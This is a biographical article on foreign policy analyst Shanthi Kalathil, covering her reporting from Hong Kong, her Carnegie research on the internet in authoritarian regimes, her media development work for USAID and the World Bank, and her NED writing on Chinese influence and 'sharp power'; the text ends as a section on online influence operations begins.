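# Shanthi Kalathil's Career in Journalism, Research and Government

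## Reporting from Hong Kong and research at Carnegie, to 2003

Shanthi Kalathil, born in 1972, is an American foreign policy analyst who studies how governments, mostly authoritarian ones, use information technology and the news media. She was a business journalist in Hong Kong before taking up the subject, then worked for two decades at think tanks, aid agencies and a democracy foundation, and joined the White House staff in January 2021. Axios' *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy* (2021) listed her democracy and human rights team among those involved in China policy.

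| Years | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Staff reporter, Hong Kong | *The Asian Wall Street Journal*, the Asian edition of the US business daily |
| From 2000 | Associate | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank in Washington |
| 2004–2006 | Senior democracy fellow | US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the government's main foreign aid agency |
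| By 2011 | Consultant on media and development | World Bank, the international development lender |
| By 2018 to January 2021 | Director, later senior director | International Forum for Democratic Studies, the research arm of the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a private US foundation funded mainly by Congress |
| January 2021 – February 2022 | Deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for democracy and human rights | National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that advises the president on security and coordinates the departments that carry out policy |
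| From April 2023 | Senior fellow | Center on Communication Leadership and Policy, a research centre at the University of Southern California |
| From February 2024 | Visiting senior fellow | Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank |

### Hong Kong

At the *Asian Wall Street Journal*, Kalathil covered Asian financial markets and Chinese market reform. According to her Carnegie Endowment staff biography, *Shanthi Kalathil*, she also wrote extensively on Hong Kong's transition to Chinese rule and the Asian economic crisis of 1997. In March 1997 she reported on an American business school that was setting up a programme on Chinese companies. On 1 July, the day Britain handed Hong Kong to China, her story ran under the headline "Democrats Vow in Calm Protest To Remain Voice of Hong Kong". The Democrats had just lost their seats because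 Beijing replaced the elected legislature with a hand-picked one at the handover. The economic crisis began the next day, when Thailand floated its currency.

Kalathil may have been writing in Hong Kong as early as 1993. Library records there list articles under the same name in *Window*, a local magazine, from 1993 to 1995. The first was *Joining the club*, on women managers, and the last was *Sobering times for China funds*, on investment in the mainland. Carnegie's biography does not mention the magazine, but the name, city and subject all fit.

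A colleague at the NSC later said that covering the handover was one of the events that led Kalathil to leave journalism for graduate study. She took a master's degree in comparative politics at the London School of Economics, focusing on how autocracies and democracies differ, and joined Carnegie in 2000. That July she was still writing about Chinese shares, in *China's Stockmarket Has a Case of the Shakes* (2000), but by February 2001 she was writing about the internet.

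### The belief under test

Kalathil worked in Carnegie's Information Revolution and World Politics Project, which William Drake had founded and the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations supported. Many in Washington at the time expected the internet to undermine dictatorships. Ronald Reagan had predicted in 1989 that the microchip would bring down totalitarianism. Bill Clinton said in March 2000 that China's attempt to crack down on the internet was "sort of like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". George W. Bush said that the internet would bring freedom to China.

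Kalathil first treated the question at length in *Internet and Asia* (2001), an essay for the *Foreign Service Journal* that found evidence on both sides. In Indonesia, opponents of President Suharto had traded uncensored news through an email list run from Maryland, which reached over 10,000 people by the end of 1995. In Burma, a 1996 law made using the internet without permission punishable by seven to fifteen years in prison. Singapore pressed all its citizens to go online and put public services there, but kept political discussion restrained. Kalathil concluded that the internet might help to destabilise authoritarian regimes without leading to liberal democracy.

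In July 2001 she and Taylor Boas, a political scientist who was also on the project, published *Internet and State Control in Authoritarian Regimes*, a working paper on China and Cuba. They noted that political science offered little support for the popular view and that a number of governments were finding ways to counter the political effects of internet use. Part of the explanation is that authoritarian governments often ran the internet from the start, whereas in the United States it grew up with little government oversight and officials had to catch up.

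### *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*

The working paper became a book, *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, in which Kalathil and Boas (2003) aimed to replace anecdotes with a systematic method. They argued that people who believed the internet was liberating treated a computer network as if it had politics of its own, seldom explained how going online would bring down a government, and counted the protests that email had assisted while ignoring the uses that helped rulers.

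Kalathil and Boas recount that Christopher Kedzie had found a correlation between email access and democracy across 144 countries, but his most recent data were from 1993, when most of the developing world was barely connected. Pippa Norris found a similar correlation across 179 countries, but it disappeared once she controlled for economic development. Richer countries tend to have both more democracy and more internet users, so the correlation alone could not show that one produced the other.

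The authors chose eight countries: China, Cuba, Singapore, Vietnam, Burma, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. They classed Singapore and Egypt as semi-authoritarian, because both held elections and allowed opposition parties but denied them real competition for office. In each country they sorted internet use into four areas and asked of each whether it weakened the regime or strengthened it:

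- **Civil society:** use by the public, by organisations at least partly independent of the state, and by dissidents. Chat rooms might carry liberal debate, or they might carry jingoism.
- **Politics and the state:** party websites, government services online, and propaganda. Putting records online can expose corruption, which may discredit a government or earn it credit for cleaning up.
- **The economy:** internet entrepreneurs, foreign investors and state development plans. Growth pleases the public now and may create a demanding middle class later.
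- **The international sphere:** exiles and advocacy groups abroad, who mostly work by influencing foreign governments, companies and consumers.

The China and Cuba chapters drew on interviews in those countries, while the other six cases relied on secondary literature and online material. The authors studied only regimes that were still in power. They left out Russia in 1991 and Indonesia in 1998, where protesters had used email and the government had fallen or nearly fallen, explaining that they distrusted these anecdotes and that the internet had been too new there to study in full. Those reasons are fair, but studying only surviving regimes is bound to make regimes look durable.

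Kalathil and Boas concluded that the internet is "not necessarily a threat" to authoritarian rule. They found that some uses challenged governments and might contribute to change later, while others helped keep them in power, and that many states were building an internet to serve their own ends. They limited their conclusion to the short and medium term and said they were not trying to prove that the internet would never undermine such regimes. In its press release for *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (2003), the Carnegie Endowment made the bolder claim that the book "shatters conventional wisdom".

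The means of control varied widely. The Carnegie Endowment's *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (2003), a rapporteur's account of the launch on 31 January, describes them country by country. Cuba rationed access, granting it to institutions instead of individuals and offering the public a national network at post offices, so it had little need to block websites. Saudi Arabia opened public access in 1999 behind one of the most extensive filters in the world. Users could ask for sites to be blocked or unblocked, and requests to block were more common. The Emirates filtered mainly pornography and had little online dissent to suppress. Vietnam wanted a software industry and controlled information haphazardly. Few people in Burma could get online, and the important online activity took place abroad, where exiles and human rights groups helped persuade some companies to leave the country but did not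 change the government. Kalathil judged that Singapore had developed the internet extensively with a negligible loss of political control, and other governments, including China's, tried to learn from it.

The authors concluded that trade and technology alone would not be enough for the United States to promote democracy, and that it might be worth supporting online government services that reduced corruption even where they did not threaten the rulers. At the launch they recommended low-tech efforts and work through bodies such as the World Trade Organization. That June, Kalathil presented the argument to officials in a talk at the State Department's Open Forum, announced by the Carnegie Endowment (2003).

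### How control worked in China

China interested Washington most, and it combined fast growth in internet use with tight political limits. The official count of users reached 33.7 million in January 2002, up 11.2 million in a year. That growth rested on a 1996 decision by a committee under the State Council, China's cabinet, which set the structure of the network. Users would connect to service providers, and providers could reach the outside world only through a few state-controlled backbone networks. Thousands of private companies could then compete for customers, but none would control a connection abroad.

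Kalathil and Boas describe how the government placed several imperfect layers of control on top of this layout. A national firewall blocked sensitive foreign sites, such as those of human rights organisations. Rules of October 2000 required service providers to report on their users. Websites had to hire censors, whom users nicknamed "cleaning ladies" or "big mamas", to clear chat rooms of offending posts. In 2001 the police spent three months inspecting more than 60,000 internet cafés, and many cafés installed software that let local security bureaus trace what customers had viewed. The government also arrested a few users. Jiang Shihua, a schoolteacher, was sentenced to two years in prison for a post about overthrowing the Communist Party, written during an online discussion of corruption.

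At the launch, one audience member who had recently returned from China said the firewall was quite porous, and another doubted a Harvard estimate of 19,000 blocked sites. Kalathil agreed that the firewall was porous, but said the government aimed to make people cautious rather than to build a foolproof wall. She said most users avoided forbidden subjects without anyone stopping them, and many had no interest in those subjects and spent their time on games and email to friends.

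Organised opponents fared worst. The China Democracy Party used email to grow from twelve members to two hundred in 1998, according to its founders, and the government then arrested members for emailing exiled dissidents. Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that had organised a large protest in Beijing in April 1999, partly online, lost its domestic websites, and its followers in China fell back on pay phones. The All-China Women's Federation, which had ties to the state, was encouraged to go online and used the web to send health advice to rural women. Internet businesses also gave the government little trouble, since they needed good relations with officials to operate.

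Kalathil and Boas judged that the state's efforts to direct the internet's political effects were "for now, succeeding". But they cautioned that China's economic plans required ever more people online, and that a larger number of more experienced users would be harder to monitor.

Writers have since called this kind of rule digital authoritarianism, meaning the use of digital technology by governments to watch, censor and manipulate people at home or abroad. The China chapter, written well before the term was common, covers much of the domestic side.

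### Where control slipped

Kalathil's 2002 essays contain the better evidence that the internet can weaken censorship. *Chinese Media and the Information Revolution* (2002), written for the *Harvard Asia Quarterly*, opens with the flooding of a tin mine in Guangxi province in July 2001, which killed scores of miners. Local authorities wanted to conceal the casualties and intimidated the local press into silence. Local journalists emailed their accounts to colleagues at regional papers, who hurried to the city and began to report hundreds dead and missing, while the official news agency, Xinhua, printed nothing. Internet users and web portals spread those reports around the country. Eventually the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, also covered the story. The central government sent investigators, and the mine's owner went to jail.

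Kalathil and Boas had found this kind of step-by-step mechanism missing from the popular argument. Officials who could silence a local paper had no power over email received in another city. The mechanism also worked with few Chinese online. A survey of 20 cities in October 2000 put internet use at 12.3 percent of urban residents, and newspapers did most of the reporting. But only local officials lost control. The central government acted under pressure, yet it was still seen as the authority that had punished the culprit. Kalathil suspected that Beijing was using the internet as a "pressure valve", letting people vent in chat rooms it could supervise so that frustration did not build up elsewhere.

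An explosion at a school in Jiangxi province in early 2001 came closer to hurting the central leadership. The government blamed a lone madman, but internet users said the school had been making its pupils assemble fireworks. Censors deleted many of the comments and closed chat rooms, but the discussion continued. Premier Zhu Rongji eventually apologised publicly for the handling of the incident, an act Kalathil and Boas call unprecedented.

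Public pressure could also be nationalist rather than liberal. In *Nationalism on the Net* (2002), published in her old newspaper, Kalathil described how the *People's Daily* set up an online forum for patriotic anger after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. By 2001, when an American spy plane came down near Hainan Island, similar anger was swamping private sites. She warned that leaders who had encouraged this feeling might be pushed into a harder foreign policy than they wanted. Asked at the launch whether the regime feared democratic or nationalist talk more, Kalathil said democratic talk was easier for censors because they knew what to delete, whereas the government sometimes wanted nationalist sentiment and sometimes did not. Another essay, "Community and Communalism in the Information Age", appeared in the *Brown Journal of World Affairs* in 2002, though some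 lists of her work misdate it to 2022.

### Reviews and objections

Reviewers disagreed about the China chapter. Christopher Hughes of the London School of Economics, writing in *The China Quarterly* in 2003, credited the authors with moving the debate beyond dissidents against the state to how technological and social change are related, but found the coverage of China too limited. John Ikenberry, in a short notice in *Foreign Affairs*, called the same chapter "a particularly illuminating example". They probably differed because Ikenberry was writing for general readers, for whom thirty pages on China is generous, while Hughes was writing for China specialists, who would expect more.

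Ernest Wilson, a University of Maryland political scientist and the discussant at the launch, praised the finding that the relationship between democracy and the internet is ambiguous. He also wanted studies of single towns and an explanation of when the internet helps or hinders reform. His criticism is fair, because the four areas are a good checklist for gathering evidence but are not weighted, so a reader cannot use them to predict which way a country will go.

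The objection that has held up best came from an unnamed audience member, who suggested that the authors might be overstating their scepticism because they allowed too little time. The internet could slowly produce a partly organised citizenry, able to respond when an opening came years later. Boas did not dispute this scenario but said it described liberalisation, not democratisation.

### The thesis after 2003

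Of the eight countries studied, only Egypt had placed no real restrictions on the internet. Kalathil and Taylor Boas found opposition groups using the web there, but did not regard them as a threat created by the internet. Among these groups was the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that could not campaign under its own name and posted its candidates' photographs and biographies online. On 25 January 2011, protesters who had organised partly through Facebook filled central Cairo. The government shut down almost all internet access on 28 January and restored it on 2 February. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

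The book underestimated how much the internet could help Egyptians mobilise against their government. It looked at established organisations with websites, but the first crowds in 2011 answered calls from loose networks of young people on Facebook, which did not exist until 2004. The internet helped to start the uprising, but its part in Mubarak's fall is much harder to judge, because the protests continued while the country was offline and he left when the army withdrew its support. Later events fit Kalathil's 2001 warning about destabilisation without democracy better. The army removed Egypt's elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in July 2013. Egypt had been the only country in the book without real internet restrictions, but from 2017 the government of Abdel Fattah el-Sisi blocked hundreds of websites.

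Cuba's experience supports the same conclusion. The government stopped rationing internet access and allowed mobile service in December 2018. Wider access brought the challenge that rationing had held off when, in July 2021, phone videos helped the largest protests in decades spread from town to town. The authorities cut connections, jailed hundreds of people and contained the protests.

The broader claim that governments can shape the internet to their own ends now looks almost too mild. In *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape*, a Carnegie essay collection, Feldstein (2025) describes an internet breaking up into national networks as governments set their own rules on platforms, speech and services. The essays cover content blocking in Indonesia and internet shutdowns around the world. One contributor, Lillian Nalwoga, cites reports that governments in Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria and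 Zambia together spend $1 billion a year on digital surveillance technology from suppliers in China, the United States and Britain.

Several of those countries hold competitive elections, so the methods have spread well beyond the kind of regime that Kalathil and Boas studied. None of their four areas covers a market in surveillance equipment on that scale. In the international sphere, they looked mainly at exiles and campaigners putting pressure on a regime from outside. Kalathil took up authoritarian governments' influence on publics abroad only later, at NED.

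## Advising on independent media for USAID and the World Bank

After Carnegie and before NED, Kalathil worked mainly on media development, which is aid to build independent news media, including the laws, skills and finances they need. Such aid goes beyond the trade and technology that *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* had judged insufficient. Kalathil produced two publications from this work. *Timor-Leste Media Assessment* (2006) is a study of one small country for USAID, and *Developing Independent Media as an Institution of Accountable Governance* (2011) is a manual for aid donors that the World Bank published.

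### Posts and dates

The Timor-Leste study confirms that Kalathil was a senior democracy fellow at USAID in February 2006, the last year usually given for the post. It also gives her title as senior media adviser. A disclaimer on the title page says the opinions are hers, not the agency's.

At the World Bank, Kalathil consulted for the Communication for Governance and Accountability Program, a unit that studied the links between the media and government reform. The work had probably begun by 2009, when the unit held the expert meetings that fed into the manual. The Center for International Media Assistance (2011), a NED initiative on whose advisory board Kalathil sat, described her that November as a regular consultant to the unit. It is unclear when the consulting ended. SID-US, a development association, dates the manual to 2008, which must be a mistake, since the expert meetings took place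 a year later.

The dates are vaguest for Kalathil's post as a non-resident associate of Georgetown University's Institute for the Study of Diplomacy. SID-US and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, both list the post without years. The only firm date is 2013, when she edited a volume for the institute. Non-resident associates normally have other jobs, so the post may well have overlapped with her consulting.

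### Assessing the media in Timor-Leste

A media assessment is a short field study that helps a donor decide what to fund. Timor-Leste, a country of about a million people north of Australia, had become independent in 2002 after Portuguese rule, Indonesian occupation and an interim United Nations administration. It had almost no tradition of a free press, and foreign donors had paid for much of the press it did have.

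Kalathil went there in January 2006 with two media experts, a translator and a logistics coordinator. They had to judge what USAID's earlier spending had achieved and work out what the media needed next. They read programme records, interviewed nearly 50 journalists, officials, campaigners and aid workers, and visited community radio stations in two districts. In two towns near the Indonesian border they also asked people at the market where they got their news.

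Radio mattered most, because many people could not read and newspapers reached the districts days late. But the national broadcaster, RTTL, estimated that it reached at most about half the population. Kalathil recounts that on the drive from Dili, the capital, to the border town of Maliana, the team kept scanning the FM dial and mostly heard silence. The signals they found seemed to come from Indonesia. In Liquica they could not listen to the local station because the power had been off for two days. One RTTL correspondent sent handwritten stories to Dili by minibus and could not pick up the broadcast to hear whether they had aired.

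Several people interviewed at the markets feared that civil war was about to break out again. Kalathil called these interviews "impressionistic and unscientific", but warned that rumour could feed unrest in the districts. That April a dispute within the army turned into fighting in Dili, and more than 100,000 people fled their homes. The crisis began in the capital, where news was easiest to get, so it is weak support for her warning.

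Dili's four daily newspapers printed fewer rumours than before, but often ran press releases almost unchanged. One government press officer had started giving reporters releases on a flash drive because they complained about retyping them. USAID had paid to train journalists and to improve the government's communications, and Kalathil worried that officials were learning to present their case faster than reporters were learning to question it.

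She was also worried about a new penal code, which the prime minister had signed in December 2005 but the president had not yet approved. According to one analysis, people who defamed public officials could face up to three years in prison under it. The code that Timor-Leste adopted in 2009 did not include criminal defamation.

Almost all the local papers outside Dili had closed as donor money declined. Kalathil thought that donors had rushed so much money into the sector after the emergency that advertisers could not support all the outlets, and that some outlets had come to expect another grant. *Talitakum*, an investigative magazine, had stopped publishing because of management problems, although its editorial staff had worked unpaid to keep it going.

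The team recommended further support in four areas: professional skills, managing media organisations, awareness and advocacy on media law, and reaching people outside Dili. Kalathil suggested building the programme around the 2007 elections. This is somewhat at odds with her advice that donors be realistic about the pace of change, and with the view of a media professional she quotes that the country was at least a generation away from having the people it needed.

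Kalathil judged USAID's past work to be "on balance, a highly positive contribution". She based this mostly on interviews, including with several people who worked for organisations that USAID had funded. One of these organisations was Internews, an American media development group. *Media development in newly independent Timor-Leste* (Bender, 2006), a separate final evaluation of Internews, also relied on stakeholders' opinions of the projects. Kalathil found the two main journalists' associations still divided, as they had been at the time of Neumann and du Toit's *An Assessment of the Media Sector in East Timor* (2002).

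Kalathil pointed out that nobody had yet completed a comprehensive survey of people's access to information. The first fully representative national survey of media use took place in the last quarter of 2006, with funding from USAID (2007). It came at the end of a project with RTTL, so it may have been unrelated to her report.

### The case for treating the press as an institution

The World Bank unit had asked governance advisers at aid agencies about the media. Many wanted to work with the media, but very few understood what media development was. Kalathil wrote the manual for these advisers so that they could commission specialists intelligently.

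Her first task was to distinguish media development from what aid workers call communication for development. Communication for development uses media to pursue other goals, as when a donor pays a radio station to broadcast advice on sanitation. Media development aims to strengthen the station itself. The difference had been clear in Timor-Leste, where community stations carried donors' programmes on health and gender but could not provide reliable news.

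Kalathil argued that an independent press, like parliaments and courts, helps make a government accountable. Donors already accepted that citizens should have a voice and that officials should be accountable, and she saw few more direct ways to achieve either. The press can also make other aid more effective, for instance by exposing the corruption that an anti-corruption programme is meant to stop. Yet most donors left the media out of their templates for assessing a country's governance, so it was rarely included in the programmes that followed.

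Kalathil argued that the press helps poor countries deal with poverty, security and schooling, so she rejected as short-sighted the usual objection that these should come first. In the manual, she asserts this more than she proves it, and relies on an earlier World Bank volume, *Public Sentinel*, edited by Pippa Norris. She conceded that accountability also depends on capable civic groups and officials willing to respond.

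### Diagnosing a country

Kalathil divides a country's media into five interdependent parts: infrastructure, professional skills, business management, laws and regulation, and a public that understands the media, along with the organisations that defend it. Training reporters achieves little if their employer cannot pay them or the law lets officials jail them.

The diagnosis has ten steps. In the first three, the adviser describes the country's politics and economy, examines the five parts, and writes a short statement of the main problems. In the next three, the adviser lists everyone with an interest in the media, from ministries and the army to owners and advertisers, then asks what each would gain or lose from a freer press and which of them might form a coalition for reform. Step seven is to classify the country by how much reform its politics will allow. The last three are to compare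 what is needed with the donor's resources and other donors' plans, describe the best programme, and choose its activities.

Kalathil included political analysis because purely technical aid often fails for political reasons. In one of her hypothetical examples, a semi-authoritarian country is opening up. The president, the courts and civic groups favour media reform, and the army opposes it but probably cannot stop it. Journalists there need training, but other donors already pay for it, so new money is better spent on helping to rewrite the outdated media law while the political opening lasts.

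### Choosing the support

The classification in step seven determines most of what follows. It depends on more than the type of government, since democracies can also have powerful opponents of media reform.

| Environment | Typical conditions | Support Kalathil suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Government, parliament and civic groups broadly favour independent media | Freedom of information laws, an independent broadcasting regulator, long-term mentoring, loans to media companies |
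| Semi-permissive | Some opening, with strong opponents or limits on what journalists can cover | Work through universities, local stations and online outlets; legal defence funds; reporting on health or the environment |
| Non-permissive | The authorities keep tight control of information | Exile media, foreign broadcasting, legal defence, media skills taught within other aid projects |

She also graded each activity by how much political will it needs, from little for training a judge in media law to a great deal for turning a state broadcaster into an independent public one. She wrote that two-week training courses, a favourite among donors, work much less well than long mentoring inside a newsroom, and that courses in investigative journalism, another favourite, are wasted on reporters who have not learned the basics.

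A television project in the Middle East shows how quickly conditions can change. The International Center for Journalists, an American training organisation, planned a joint programme with independent stations in Jordan, Syria and Lebanon. Soon after the launch in 2007, the Syrian station withdrew and the Jordanian authorities refused to let Jordan's new private station broadcast. The organisers turned to Jordan's state television, which worked with the Lebanese station to produce 16 long reports on subjects such as pollution and water. The project trained more than 30 journalists. It survived by avoiding the most sensitive subjects, on the theory that journalists could later apply the same skills to politics.

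Kalathil acknowledged that the countries most in need of media development tend to allow the least of it. Outside help can also endanger the people it reaches, and she advised donors never to give trainees' names to government administrators.

### Does media aid work, and does it last?

The main doubt about media aid is that its effects are hard to measure and may disappear when the funding ends. Kalathil distinguished several levels of result. Counting the journalists trained is easy but shows almost nothing. It is harder to tell whether they do better work, and harder still to tell whether the media as a whole has become more independent or the country better governed. At each successive level, more causes other than the programme could explain the change.

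She recommended recording conditions before a programme begins, budgeting for surveys, and hiring independent assessors. Where direct evidence is lacking, a donor can use a substitute, such as the number of defamation cases the government brings each year. This measure can mislead because cases also fall when journalists stop publishing criticism. Kalathil similarly warned that donors can seldom show that their own programmes changed the scores in international press freedom rankings.

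This advice is sensible, but it omits the most obvious way to separate a programme's effect from everything else happening in a country, which is to compare outlets that received help with similar ones that did not. Kalathil also acknowledged that strict reporting of results might not suit countries emerging from war, where the need for media aid is often greatest. The organisations that ran the projects supplied all the manual's case studies, so the successes it describes are largely self-reported.

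Kalathil advised donors to plan from the start for how media outlets would survive after a grant ended. She wanted them to commit for years, line up others to take over, teach managers to run a business, and avoid both flooding a market with new outlets and favouring one or two. The best example in the manual is Kosovo, where USAID and the Open Society Institute, a private foundation, backed two new television stations after the war of 1999. The funders shared their plans, paid for equipment and operations over several years, and required each station to work towards supporting itself. By 2008 both were financially viable and together had half the television audience. Favouring two stations broke Kalathil's general rule, but she made an exception for places where people would otherwise have little independent news. Kosovo was also unusually easy for donors to work in because it was under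 UN administration.

Burundi is the more sobering case. A government inquiry there in about 2004 found that eight of ten radio stations got 80 percent of their money from foreign donors. A new broadcasters' association, supported by the aid group Panos Paris, pressed for relief, and the government cut taxes and transmission charges. By 2010 the association had 13 members and its own training centre. But better finances could not protect the main private stations in May 2015, when armed men attacked them during a failed coup. The government kept most of them off the air long afterwards.

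Kalathil's advice to line up successors also depends on other donors being available. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and USAID closed as a separate agency that July. News organisations in many countries lost grants at almost the same time, and few other donors could replace USAID, which had been one of the world's largest funders of independent media.

### Diplomacy and technology

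Kalathil's work for Georgetown and the Aspen Institute, a Washington policy organisation, went beyond media aid. In her introduction to *Diplomacy, Development and Security in the Information Age* (2013), published by Georgetown's Institute for the Study of Diplomacy, she argued that constant global communication had made transparency and volatility lasting features of international affairs. The eight essays that follow examine how this affects diplomacy, development and security, though not all focus on technology. Andrew Puddephatt wrote about transparency in aid programmes, and Séverine Arsène wrote about China's communications technology strategy in Africa, a subject related to Kalathil's later work on China's information power.

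Kalathil wrote *Adapting for the Global Diplomatic Arena* (2014) for the Aspen Institute. It reports on a meeting of 25 diplomats, executives, academics and non-profit leaders from the United States, China and Myanmar. They compared how the American and Chinese governments approached Southeast Asia, then acted out a crisis in which the two competed for advantage in Myanmar. The Aspen Institute's *As the World Tweets* summarizes the meeting's first conclusion as being that technology matters but diplomats should not neglect people.

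## Leading NED's International Forum for Democratic Studies

Kalathil worked until January 2021 at NED, a private foundation founded in 1983, during the Reagan administration, to support political parties, trade unions, news media and civic groups abroad. Congress gave it $170 million for the 2018 fiscal year and $300 million for 2020. The money comes through the State Department, but NED's own board decides how to spend it.

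The Forum does research and does not award those grants. The National Endowment for Democracy's *About the International Forum for Democratic Studies* lists the Forum's work as publishing reports, holding events and hosting visiting fellows. Its main fellowship has supported more than 400 people from over 100 countries.

Kalathil was director by March 2017, when she signed a report as director, and she still used that title in *How to Respond to China's Authoritarian Challenge* in the summer of 2018. She was senior director by the time of *Digital Authoritarianism*, an episode of Power 3.0, the podcast she hosted with Christopher Walker, NED's vice president for studies and analysis. Their guest, the Russia specialist Alina Polyakova, was then at the Brookings Institution, which she left in 2020, so Kalathil's promotion probably came in late 2018 or 2019.

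### *Beyond the Great Firewall*

Kalathil and Taylor Boas found in 2003 that China could control the internet at home. Kalathil's *Beyond the Great Firewall*, which the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA) published in March 2017, examined Chinese influence abroad. She argued that the government had gone beyond censoring stories and promoting itself. It was now using three channels to try to influence how other countries made news, software and films.

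The first was international news. China's government put pressure on foreign reporters, expanded its own broadcasters and gave aid to media in developing countries, which was close to Kalathil's old field. It had promised to train 1,000 African media workers a year, and in Zambia it helped the state broadcaster, ZNBC, extend its FM signal across the country. Western media aid is meant to produce journalists who can criticise both their government and the donor. Chinese training favoured "constructive journalism", which stresses solutions and plays down bad news about governments. One independent analysis found that ZNBC favoured the ruling party. Chinese money did not create this bias, which was decades old, but the stronger signal spread it to more of the country.

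The second channel was internet governance. The United States wanted companies, engineers, civic groups and governments to share decisions about the network. China and Russia wanted governments to decide, through the United Nations, and claimed that each state had a right to control the internet within its borders. At a UN conference in 2012, 89 countries signed a revised telecommunications treaty that China supported, while 55, including the United States, rejected it. China had less success in 2015, when it got the word "multilateral" into a UN document on the internet but failed to remove "freedom of expression" and "democratic".

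Hollywood was the third. China admitted 34 foreign films a year and gave the studios a quarter of ticket sales. A co-production with a Chinese company was exempt from the quota and earned the foreign studio half, but it had to include "positive Chinese elements". Censors had to approve every film. In a leaked 2013 email, Sony's representative in China advised against a scene in *Pixels* in which aliens damage the Great Wall, because it would not help the Chinese release. The wall is not damaged in the finished film. Another leaked email, about *RoboCop*, recommended changing every version worldwide, since bloggers would otherwise compare them and notice the Chinese edit.

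Kalathil doubted that the Chinese state directed each purchase of a studio or cinema chain, because businesses that wanted access to the Chinese market already had reason to please the government. She also expected studios to look elsewhere if Chinese ticket sales became less attractive, and there are signs that some have. In a 2019 trailer for *Top Gun: Maverick*, which the Chinese company Tencent was helping to finance, the Taiwanese flag was missing from the hero's jacket. Tencent later withdrew. The flag was back when the film opened in 2022, and the film was not released in China.

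### Advice to Congress

Kalathil (2017) presented the three channels to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that May in *Media and Beyond*. She added a concern that China's weak privacy standards might spread with internet-connected household devices, a market China hoped to lead. She also cited a ranking of 22 internet and telecommunications companies that put the Chinese firms Baidu and Tencent among the worst on free expression and privacy.

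Most of her recommendations were for work outside government. She wanted support for independent media and for researchers tracking Chinese influence, and more international comparisons of how companies treat their users' rights. She said American media and technology firms should take a common position in their dealings with Beijing. But she also asked democracies to take a more active part in internet governance and to scrutinise efforts to use their markets for political influence.

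The Commission's annual report that November included a section on Chinese information controls, global media and internet diplomacy. Other witnesses had discussed the same topics, so it is hard to say how much of the section came from Kalathil. The Commission's recommendations were tougher than hers. It asked Congress to make all staff of Chinese state media register as foreign agents and to require clear labels on content that the Chinese government sponsored.

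The following March, Kalathil (2018) made a more pointed case to a House subcommittee. Publishers and technology companies often said that accepting a little Chinese censorship allowed them to deliver everything else, which she called the "greater good" argument. The academic publisher Springer Nature used it to defend blocking a small share of its articles in China. Cambridge University Press had also agreed to block articles on subjects such as Tibet and the Tiananmen Square massacre, but reversed the decision after academics protested.

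Kalathil replied that Chinese officials cared only whether a democracy would compromise its values at all, and that "degree is unimportant". She offered no direct evidence of how officials thought, but she pointed out that the list of forbidden subjects kept growing. This suggests that a publisher who gives up a few articles can expect demands for more.

She made six proposals:

- expose Chinese influence activities and share good ways of handling them;
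- help local media report on China, especially where expertise is thin;
- make agreements with Chinese state bodies public;
- defend academic freedom and free expression collectively;
- set voluntary standards within each industry;
- build solidarity among democracies dealing with China, an aim she later pursued in government.

The fourth and fifth follow from her view that China could pick off publishers and universities one at a time. She also warned that xenophobia and heavy-handed restrictions would weaken democracies and support the Party's claim that they were hypocritical.

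Some members wanted stronger measures. *U.S. Responses to China's Foreign Influence Operations* (2018), the transcript of the House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, records a discussion of Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's language and culture centres. The United States had 103 of them, and Representative Joe Wilson had just introduced a bill to make them register as foreign agents. Kalathil would not comment on the bill but wanted universities to disclose their agreements. She also said that institutions short of money found it very hard to refuse. Another witness, Aynne Kokas of the University of Virginia, thought more federal money for teaching Chinese would remove the need for the institutes.

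That August, Congress put financial pressure on universities that hosted an institute by barring the Defense Department from funding their Chinese-language teaching unless the department granted a waiver. Almost all the institutes had closed by 2023.

### Sharp power

In *Beyond the Great Firewall*, Kalathil had not settled on a name for what she was describing. Soft power, the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for influence through attraction, did not seem to go far enough. She suggested that "smart power", a mix of soft and hard power, came closer. In November 2017 Walker and Jessica Ludwig, a colleague at the Forum, introduced the term "sharp power" in *Foreign Affairs*. A Forum report that December applied it to Chinese and Russian influence in Argentina, Peru, Poland and Slovakia. Ted Yoho, the chairman of the House subcommittee, was using the term by March 2018.

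Sharp power works by censorship, manipulation and distraction rather than attraction. The National Endowment for Democracy's *China’s International Influence on Democracy* describes a determination "to monopolize ideas, suppress alternative narratives, and exploit partner institutions". A Chinese-funded centre would be exercising sharp power if it got its host university to cancel a talk on Tibet, whereas a Chinese film festival abroad is soft power.

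At the House hearing, Representative Gerald Connolly asked how much goodwill China could earn from building ports and hospitals when it brought in its own workers. Kalathil answered that the Chinese government was often less interested in goodwill than in gaining a strategic advantage. She, Walker and Ludwig similarly argued in *Forget Hearts and Minds*, published by *Foreign Policy* in September 2018, that a government can benefit from sharp power without making itself popular. Their second article, *The Cutting Edge of Sharp Power*, appeared in the *Journal of Democracy* in January 2020. Kalathil later cited it when she predicted that Chinese-owned platforms would remove more of what the Party disliked from conversations abroad.

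Nye accepted the term "sharp power" but, in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2018, classed it as a kind of hard power and warned democracies not to overreact. He argued that they should accept open broadcasting abroad by Xinhua, China's state news agency, as soft power, but expose China Radio International's secret backing of foreign stations. Kalathil had described the same radio network, in which a Beijing subsidiary owned 60 percent of an American company that leased airtime.

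Nye's test of openness is easier to apply than a test of attraction, but some cases remain hard to classify. Confucius Institutes, which Kalathil called one of the clearest examples of sharp power, operated openly but often under agreements that universities kept private, and their activities varied by campus.

### How online influence operations work

By 2020 Kalathil was writing about authoritarian regimes more generally. Her article *The Evolution of Authoritarian Digital Influence* (2020), in the National Defense University's journal *PRISM*, covered Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and China.

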